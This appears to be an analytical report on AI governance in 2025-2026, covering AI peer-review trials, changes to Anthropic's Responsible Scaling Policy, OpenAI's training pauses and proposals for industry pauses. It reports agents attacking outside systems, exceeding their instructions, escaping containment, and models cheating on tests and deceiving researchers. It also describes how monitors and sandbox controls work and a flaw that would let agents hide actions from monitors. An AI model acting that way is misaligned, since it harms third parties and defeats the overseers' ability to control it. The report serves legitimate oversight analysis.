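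The evidence on quality is weaker. Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues chose these 100 from reviews in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. The judges usually thought that taking the advice improved a review, but the test did not measure how much the tool improved reviews across the conference, where reviewers adopted about 18% of all suggestions.

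The trial also did not establish whether better-written reviews led to better decisions. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. A higher acceptance rate would have been hard to interpret anyway, since the aim is to accept the right papers. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports both benefits and tensions, based on a survey and interviews with reviewers who had received the feedback. According to Kim and colleagues, the tensions were between saving time and keeping reviews fair and accountable.

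For its 2026 conference, ICLR adopted separate rules requiring reviewers to disclose any use of language models. The feedback trial had not tested whether disclosure works.

### AI-written reviews at AAAI-26

In autumn 2025, the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence published AI-written reviews alongside human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes the pilot, in which all 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review. The system wrote all the reviews in less than a day for under $1 each, using computing credits donated by OpenAI. The AI reviews did not replace any human reviewer and gave no score or recommendation.

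Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about a single review. On average they rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in spotting technical errors. They also found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. About 54% considered the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

These ratings came from people who chose to reply. About two-thirds of the questionnaires on human reviews came from authors, while about two-thirds of those on AI reviews came from reviewers. Both groups rated the AI reviews higher, and authors favoured them more strongly. But authors may resent a reviewer who gives their paper a low score, and the AI gave no scores.

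Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors they had inserted into published papers. It found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a model given a single simple instruction. This supports the view that AI can find real faults, but the test did not count false alarms, one of the main complaints in the survey.

Every paper received an AI review, so the pilot had no comparison group. Only 14% of reviewers and other committee members said the AI review had changed their view of a paper, but people are often poor judges of what influenced them. The organisers could have measured the effect on human scores and decisions with almost no extra effort by withholding the AI reviews from a random tenth of the papers, though about 2,300 papers would then have missed a possibly helpful review.

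Later trials use more informative designs. NeurIPS, the third large machine learning conference, is running a 2026 experiment that randomly assigns which papers each participating reviewer handles without help, which with open-ended access to an AI model and which with more structured guidance. This should help separate the effect of using AI from the effect of a rule about it, provided that reviewers don't use their own AI tools on the papers they are supposed to review without help.

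### STOC 2027's experimental rules

AI has also made it easier to write papers, which puts pressure on conferences before review begins. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, first tried to help authors improve their work. Before they submitted, its *Experimental Program* for 2026 offered them feedback from a tool, based on Google's Gemini model, that could find mathematical mistakes.

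STOC adopted rules for 2027 that demand more of authors. The program committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and name their authors, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI. The committee calls the rules experimental, but they apply to everyone, so there is no comparison group.

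STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. Its public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. Whether the rules failed depends on how many submissions STOC would have received in 2027 without them, which nobody knows. The rules reduced submissions by about 17% if that number was 2,000, but increased them by 11% if it was 1,500, perhaps because some authors welcomed the clear permission to use AI.

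The limit of five papers applies to each author, so total submissions can still double if more people submit one or two papers each. The conference could better judge the limit's effect by checking its records for how many authors submitted more than five papers in earlier years. If hardly anyone did, the limit could not have made much difference, however many papers arrived in 2027.

The videos and public names are meant instead to discourage people from submitting work they don't understand, and they could succeed even if the number of submissions doubled. To check whether they work, the committee could record how often reviewers find serious errors, how many authors withdraw papers after questions, and how much time reviewers spend on hopeless submissions. Since STOC introduced several rules at once, even a clear improvement would not show which rules caused it.

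The committee could still test the videos separately by showing them to a random half of each paper's reviewers and asking every reviewer, before any discussion, whether the authors understood their proof. If the two halves gave the same answers and were equally accurate, later committees could stop asking authors to make videos, unless the requirement had deterred people from submitting weak papers.

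## Anthropic's provisional safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, wrote the rules in this case for itself and also judges whether its models have triggered them. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards against weapons misuse, although it had not established that the model needed them. It called the safeguards precautionary and said it might remove them. In late 2026 its policy still committed it to keep or improve on them, but it had given up a much broader promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models.

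### The policy of 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards, and grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under ASL-2, the baseline, Anthropic trained models to refuse dangerous requests and protected their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 was stricter, and the company left the levels above it largely undefined because it did not yet know what more capable models would require.

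If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to stop development. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's original wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic hoped the policy would also influence its competitors. Within a few months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies, OpenAI's being its Preparedness Framework.

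The first version of the policy relied on tests specified in advance. A revision in October 2024 instead required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold. If the evidence was unclear, the company now had to act as if the model might be dangerous.

### Acting without proof

The threshold at issue in 2025 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had judged that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below this threshold. But that model had improved on some related tasks, so the company decided to prepare ASL-3 safeguards for its next most advanced model.

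Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the evidence on Opus 4 in general terms. The model did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks that stand in for parts of weapons work, including acquiring viruses. Experts who tested it saw more worrying behaviour, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, improved less and was not close to the threshold.

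This evidence shows that Opus 4 was more capable than its predecessor, but not that a novice could use it to complete a weapon, which nobody can safely test from start to finish. Anthropic conceded that evaluating this risk takes longer as models approach a threshold. It was confident only that Opus 4 did not need the next level of safeguards, ASL-4.

Anthropic's announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, says the company's policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that it has not yet determined to be sufficiently far below a threshold. On that wording, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 or hold the model back until it knew more. The announcement also says the policy allowed Anthropic to err on the side of caution, which makes the decision sound more voluntary than it was.

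The case for acting early depends on the burden of the safeguards being small compared with the possible harm. Suppose the burden is *c*, and the safeguards would prevent a loss *H* if the model turned out to be dangerous, which has probability *p*. They are worth having whenever *pH* is greater than *c*. If *H* is 10,000 and *c* is 10 (both invented figures), the threshold is a 0.1% chance of danger. By the same reasoning, the safeguards are hard to remove, because the company would first have to become almost certain that the model was safe.

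### What the safeguards covered

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, which are language models that read what users type and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of harmful information. Anthropic described prohibited, permitted and borderline uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold included three other kinds of weapon.

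Anthropic was mostly concerned with universal jailbreaks, ways of wording requests that reliably get past a model's defences. Its advisers believed that an attacker would need repeated help over a long period, so the classifiers were not meant to stop someone from looking up a single well-known fact. The company also searched past conversations for misuse, paid outsiders who found jailbreaks and planned to fix new ones within days or weeks. Vetted users, such as legitimate scientists, could get exemptions.

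Anthropic protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls. For example, a second person had to approve each employee's access, and the company limited how fast data could leave its secure systems. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit would give the company more time to notice a theft. ASL-3 was meant to stop criminals, terrorists and most other attackers, but not governments that specifically targeted Anthropic.

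On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security requirement so that it no longer had to protect the weights against "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have or can request access to systems that process them. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic explains that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to lead to this. The argument is reasonable, but the company could have made it months earlier. Because the requirement changed just before it applied, outsiders can't easily tell whether the analysis or the deadline prompted the change. Around the launch, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accused the company of dropping earlier promises.

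### What happened to the provisional status

Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. This exit condition was loose, since the company set no deadline for reaching a conclusion and did not say what result would be sufficient. If it never reached a conclusion, the safeguards would stay, which was the safer default.

The condition then became harder to meet. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A large trial it had supported in a real laboratory also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time the results arrive.

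Anthropic was more definite about later models. According to a summary in Hugo Bowne-Anderson's *CB Threat Models*, it judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold for helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* reports that the company then concluded that Claude Mythos 5 met this threshold but not the one for novel weapons. These findings support the 2025 decision but don't prove that Opus 4 itself had crossed the threshold, a question that mattered little once stronger models had crossed it.

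Anthropic mostly tightened the safeguards after that. The 2026 policy commits it to classifiers at least as robust as the first ones. Anthropic also applied protections against novel weapons to Mythos 5, although it had found that the model did not meet the threshold for them. By October it had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the outsiders it paid to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the system at least matched the outsiders, a goal the company met almost three months early. Anthropic kept some models under ASL-2, and its first Risk Report, in February 2026, assessed them separately.

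The safeguards had one large lapse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic admitted in its August 2026 Risk Report that the biological classifiers had been off for contractors' conversations for eleven months. Contractors are easier to identify than anonymous members of the public, which limits the danger, but Anthropic still failed to apply a central part of ASL-3 to them. The public learned of the lapse through a kind of report that the company had required of itself only since February.

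### The promise to pause

That requirement came with version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The strictest measures, such as protecting the most capable models against well-resourced attackers, are among the industry recommendations. Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

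The promise to pause changed as follows.

| Version | In force from | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause training if the company cannot keep up with the necessary safety procedures |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Do not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Delay as needed if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all close competitors have strong safeguards that it has not yet matched |
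| 3.4 | July 2026 | The same two cases, with a statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in others |

Neither of the two remaining cases covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Both also require "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. Under the new version, the company may therefore have no duty to delay if it is uncertain about its competitors, whereas in 2025 it had to add safeguards if it was uncertain about a model's abilities.

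Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible. Anthropic decided against defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, because it thought this would defeat their purpose.

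Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company also cited increased competition in a statement to Business Insider.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some have concluded that no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything, and ask why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot. This is a serious problem for a policy partly meant to set an example. In 2023 Anthropic already knew it had competitors and could have made the promise conditional on their behaviour from the start. People who joined, funded or defended the company because of the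 stronger version had reason to feel misled.

The company may still be right about the risk. A pause by one developer achieves little if the others quickly catch up, and could do harm if they are more reckless. But a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the developer, which is also when the developer will find the best arguments for changing the promise.

### Moving the thresholds

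Anthropic can also change what a rule requires by redefining the threshold that triggers it. In May 2026 it rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new definition counts only models that can replace scarce human experts and leaves out other ways a model could help. The definition is narrower in that respect, but the rewrite also lowered the amount of harm that counts, from damage far beyond that of COVID-19 to damage comparable with it. The net effect is unclear, and the change may have made little practical difference because the company already applied the threshold's protections to a model below it.

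The way Anthropic tests for that threshold gives more cause for concern. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the company's conclusion rested mostly on exercises in which people judged whether the model's advice was good enough. Such exercises are slow, so they can fall behind a model that improves every few months. gentic.news argues that measurement difficulties bias companies towards finding that a model has not crossed a threshold, and suggests adding intermediate warning levels. Anthropic avoided this bias in its 2025 decision by not waiting for a positive finding.

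The threshold for automated AI research has caused the most trouble. Under version 3.4, a model meets it if it could replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without AI's help, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Because progress compounds, if a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, doubling the rate would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

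METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw confidential data on this question. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a rate 1.97 times the baseline from Anthropic's figures. In the example above, that would be a 76-fold improvement instead of 81-fold, a difference too small to be important. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

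On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models. As in 2025, it acted before the evidence was conclusive, but the consequences were now much milder. The policy commits the company to security research, detailed records of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and outside review of its reports. It requires a pause only if one of the two cases involving competitors applies. Less than nine months earlier, the company had removed its general promise to pause, which could have been costly to keep at this threshold.

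### Revisable or easy to abandon

Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and list the differences. Outsiders can therefore see every change, but they have no right to comment on it beforehand or block it.

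Being able to revise its rules let the company correct mistakes and replace the outdated tests of 2023. In 2024 it admitted to small breaches, including finishing some tests three days late. It explained that testing every three months had led to rushed work, and extended the interval to six months. In April 2026 it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 reduced the number of employees guaranteed an unredacted risk report but required the company to disclose when it had removed something from the public version.

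The ASL-3 safeguards were usefully revisable. Anthropic adopted them on incomplete evidence, kept them while the evidence was unclear, and improved them as it learned more. But by its own account the burden was reasonable, so its record with them is weak evidence that it would keep a burdensome rule. The promise to pause was such a rule, and Anthropic gave it up based on a forecast about competitors, before anyone could see how it worked in practice.

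On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This shows that the company is willing to accept some delay without its 2023 promise, although the pause covers only releases and the promise also covered training. A voluntary pause is also easier to end than a promised one. Anthropic could make its policy harder to abandon, but still easy to correct, by requiring the trust's consent for any change that weakens a safeguard and publishing such changes a few months before they take effect. Changes that strengthen a safeguard could continue to apply at once.

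## OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped some of its most advanced AI training, months after Anthropic had withdrawn its general promise to pause. The first pause followed a security incident in July and ended in stages during August. OpenAI announced the second on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. Between the pauses it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI set the conditions for ending both pauses and decided when it had met them.

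### What the Preparedness Framework requires

OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. The second version (2025) tracks three kinds of ability that could cause severe harm: making biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and improving AI itself. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each ability has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a model that reaches "High", and must also have them during development if the model reaches "Critical", because such a model could do serious damage before anyone outside the company uses it.

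A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level.

Taken literally, this exit condition is easy to meet, because OpenAI only has to write the standards. A separate passage also requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but OpenAI chooses the tests and decides how much remaining risk to accept.

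OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a delegate, makes the final decision and may act without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the full board can reverse it. Nobody outside the company has to approve the decision, and OpenAI also decides whether a model needs outside testing.

The 2025 version gives detailed examples of safeguards only for the High level. OpenAI expected to update the Framework before any model reached the Critical level. It was still planning that update on 18 August 2026, eleven days after it announced that Astra might already have reached that level.

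### What stopped and what continued

OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 followed incidents in which its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, exceeded their instructions on US government websites over the summer, and gained limited internet access without permission in September, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) and *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026).

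Both pauses mainly concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Some of these tasks let the model run programs or use online tools, so it can affect other people's systems long before release.

OpenAI described the August halts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and the company's products continued. In *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, 吴 (2026) described a wider halt in September that also covered tests and tool use.

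| Halt | What stopped | What continued | Condition for restarting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause after the July incident | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Products and other research | Better-protected training systems and wider monitoring | Over by 18 August |
| Hold on Astra work, from 7 August | Internal work with Astra that fell short of new security controls | Astra work that met the controls | Each task had to meet the controls | Many tasks still on hold on 18 August |
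| Hold on the largest planned run | A reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra | Smaller runs and tests | Tested safeguards and more evidence that models behave as intended | Restarted on 28 August |
| Second pause, announced on 25 September | Training, tests and tool use with the newest models | Released products | OpenAI is "confident" that it has additional safeguards | Ended on 1 October |
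| GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld on 28 September | Release of the model | Releases of cheaper models | The model has to meet OpenAI's safety "bar" | GPT-6.2 Astra released instead on 17 November |

OpenAI judged all of these conditions itself. It disclosed the two-week pause only after the pause had ended, although staff had said at a security conference in early August that the company was slowing its research.

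### Detailed conditions in August

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research systems. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided task by task whether work could resume.

OpenAI said on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model was Critical. It paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about the delay. The slowdown may have been the first public case of a leading laboratory holding back a model because of cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

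The company's post of 18 August lists what it now required:

- Tasks that run code written by a model must take place in more strongly isolated environments.
- A single security failure must not be enough to give a model access to the internet or to other internal networks.
- Automated systems must keep testing these barriers with simulated attacks.
- Monitors must cover all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. With Astra, they must cover every use of tools.
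- If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise they are expected to pause the activity.

An engineer inside OpenAI could check most of these requirements for each task. The condition for the largest run was vaguer, since OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" (evidence that its models behave as intended) but did not specify how much. It restarted the run ten days later, after the new requirements "were put in place", but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

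On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and published some of its evidence that the model was safe to release. One test gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the security systems around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

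These are large improvements, but they leave some uncertainty. Even if a model never cheated in 100 tests, its true rate could be as high as about 3%. At a refusal rate of 91.5%, roughly one request in twelve got past the model's own defences, so OpenAI also relied on monitors and other filters. The results also came from Astra, but the large run was training its successors, which could behave differently.

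OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the Critical rating and 27 days after first raising the possibility, as Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. The company initially gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. Axios also reported this limit in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

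### A promise to be confident in September

The new requirements were tested in practice on 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted. According to 吴's summary of OpenAI's account, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and staff began to review it three minutes later, but they did not end the training task until two and a half hours had passed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that the kill switch had failed.

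OpenAI considered this incident less serious than the earlier ones, and the monitors clearly worked. The response appears to have exceeded the August rule's 30-minute limit, unless the alert was below the highest priority and the limit did not apply. Outsiders can raise this question because OpenAI had published the limit. The barriers were also weaker than OpenAI had believed when it restarted the run, which suggests that it had been too lenient in judging whether it met its August condition, or that it had not yet applied the new controls everywhere.

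Five days later OpenAI paused again. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to need further pauses. In that promise, OpenAI did not specify which safeguards it meant, how it would test them or who would have to be confident. Condon reported the promise alongside calls by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic for a slowdown.

This vagueness was defensible at first, because OpenAI had only just begun to work out what had gone wrong, and a detailed list written on the first day might have covered the wrong weaknesses. But it could have published a list once it understood the problem and before it restarted training. Instead it resumed training on 1 October, two days after a White House meeting on AI safety, and told the public on 23 October. For three weeks, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still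 in force.

OpenAI did substantial work in those six days. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an offline training environment and a large effort to find ways out of it. Teams of AI agents tried to break through the barriers and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. Removing internet access is a bigger change than anything on the August list, so the September pause may have produced better protection despite its weaker exit condition.

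A condition such as "no agent gets out during a test of this size" would have described much of this work in advance. OpenAI had used a more informative approach with another model, which it had trained for long tasks. After that model behaved in ways that existing tests had missed, the company paused internal access, turned the failures into new tests, and then restored only limited access, as it explains in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*.

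### The model that OpenAI withheld

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model had tried to deceive researchers and that OpenAI had planned to release it in October.

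This decision was probably a greater loss to OpenAI than a short training pause would have been, because the company gave up a nearly finished product. It also shows that good results for one model do not carry over to the next. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date.

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before, and it released GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra while the larger model stayed unreleased, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra, not with the version it had withheld. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

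OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has a section on safety and alignment, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reported that the model had stricter cyber safeguards, which could hamper some legitimate security research. But Jain's statement had not defined the standard in a way that let outsiders compare the two models. If OpenAI had published the rate of unauthorised actions that disqualified GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders could have seen how much its replacement had improved.

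### What outside evaluators verified

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. Reuters reported the findings in October. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its released products, but they had not verified the fixes.

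The review confirmed that the monitoring had faults, but it did not confirm that the later version worked. It also took place before the September pause, so it could not show whether OpenAI was right to resume training. These limits matter because the August conditions relied heavily on monitoring. OpenAI's assurance also covered only safeguards on released products, while the pauses concerned models still in training.

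Outsiders had firmer evidence on a few other points. While testing its barriers, OpenAI found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers have published a record of the flaw and released corrected versions, which confirms that the tests found at least one real problem. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Education also issued statements about the incidents on their websites. The Commission reported that agents had obtained no non-public information, and the Department found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases.

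Transluce, another evaluator, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Outsiders can sometimes detect such activity on their own systems, but they cannot see whether a training run has stopped or which controls apply when it restarts.

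In August OpenAI promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra's abilities. The system card, a document OpenAI published with the model, refers to internal and external testing of the safeguards, which OpenAI calls "rigorous". Testing whether users can misuse a finished model is different from checking the security of the systems that train it. The two August posts on the training pauses name no outside organisation that had confirmed the new controls.

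### What the pauses cost

OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though it noted that this figure varies widely between tasks. Unlike a pause, monitoring is permanent, and it requires more computing power as OpenAI runs more agents.

InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти знову намагалися обійти ізоляцію* (2026) reports that tests of the barriers during the second pause used hundreds of billions of tokens, the pieces of text and other data that models process. OpenAI cautioned that this number measures the scale of the testing, not how many problems it found. Customers pay $8 per million tokens that GPT-6.2 Astra reads and $40 per million it writes. At those prices, 300 billion tokens would cost between $2.4 million and $12 million, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size.

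The delay was probably a greater burden. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Astra's safeguards can also interrupt users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. If the monitor flags a task that a customer's own software runs through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops entirely.

### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

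On a favourable reading, OpenAI showed that a laboratory will stop when its safety policy requires it. OpenAI acted in August before establishing that Astra was Critical, and Anthropic had taken the same approach with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI also accepted delays while both companies were preparing for expected stock market listings. Days before OpenAI's August decision, Anthropic had concluded from its own safety report that it did not need to pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign. In her view, laboratories need enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, which a fixed-length delay does not guarantee.

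OpenAI also went beyond the Framework's requirements when it stopped training after the July incident without waiting for a capability threshold, and later when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. The Framework allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI publicly admits doing so and remains safer than the competitor. OpenAI did not invoke this exception in its August and September posts.

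On the less favourable reading, OpenAI did not meet the Framework's requirement to "halt further development", because it never halted all work on Astra. It can argue that the controls it announced on 7 August were the standards the Framework demanded, so work that complied with them could continue. But that would mean the required halt ended on the day it began. OpenAI had also set itself the task of updating the Framework before reaching this point, and had not done so.

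OpenAI had reasons to pause besides its policy. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* listed several senior safety and ethics staff who had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, considered the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing a misaligned model, but thought more researchers would have left without it. He expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

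The August pause supports the favourable reading for delays of a few weeks. OpenAI published its requirements while much of the work was still on hold, and it kept some runs stopped after the largest had resumed. The September pause is weaker evidence because the company announced neither a testable condition nor the restart. Neither pause shows what OpenAI would do if its safeguards needed a year of work while a competitor moved ahead.

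### When a company judges its own exit condition

OpenAI was in the best position to judge whether its safeguards were ready, because it could inspect every system and talk to the engineers who built them. It could also act within hours, whereas an outside review that takes months is of little use in a six-day pause. Publishing every weakness before fixing it would also help attackers.

But the company does not bear all the harm from restarting too early. Suppose, in invented figures, that another month of testing would cost it 100 and remove the remaining risk of an accident that would do 10,000 in damage. If the company had to pay for all the damage, waiting would be worthwhile whenever the chance of an accident was above 1%. If other people bore nine-tenths of the damage, waiting would benefit the company only when the chance was above 10%. At a 5% risk, it could sincerely say it was confident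 and restart, even though the people exposed to the accident would want it to wait.

Fear of losing customers or staff narrows this gap, since a public accident can harm a company much more than the direct damage does. But the gap is still large enough that "confident" means little without a number or a test.

OpenAI could resume training without waiting for outside approval, then give an evaluator such as METR 30 days to check the new safeguards in confidence. If the evaluator had not approved them by then, the run would stop again by default. OpenAI could still act quickly, but it would have a reason to give the evaluator access early. It could also announce each restart on the day it happens, which would take very little effort and reveal no weakness to an attacker.

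## Calls for an industry-wide pause, 2023 to 2026

Because competitors can carry on when one company stops training, researchers and executives have repeatedly proposed that the leading laboratories slow down together. In March 2023 an open letter called for a halt of at least six months, but no leading laboratory announced one. In the second half of 2026, AI employees and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI made new proposals, mostly for slower development rather than a halt.

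### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the pause to agree on shared safety protocols, and independent experts would audit compliance. If the laboratories did not stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

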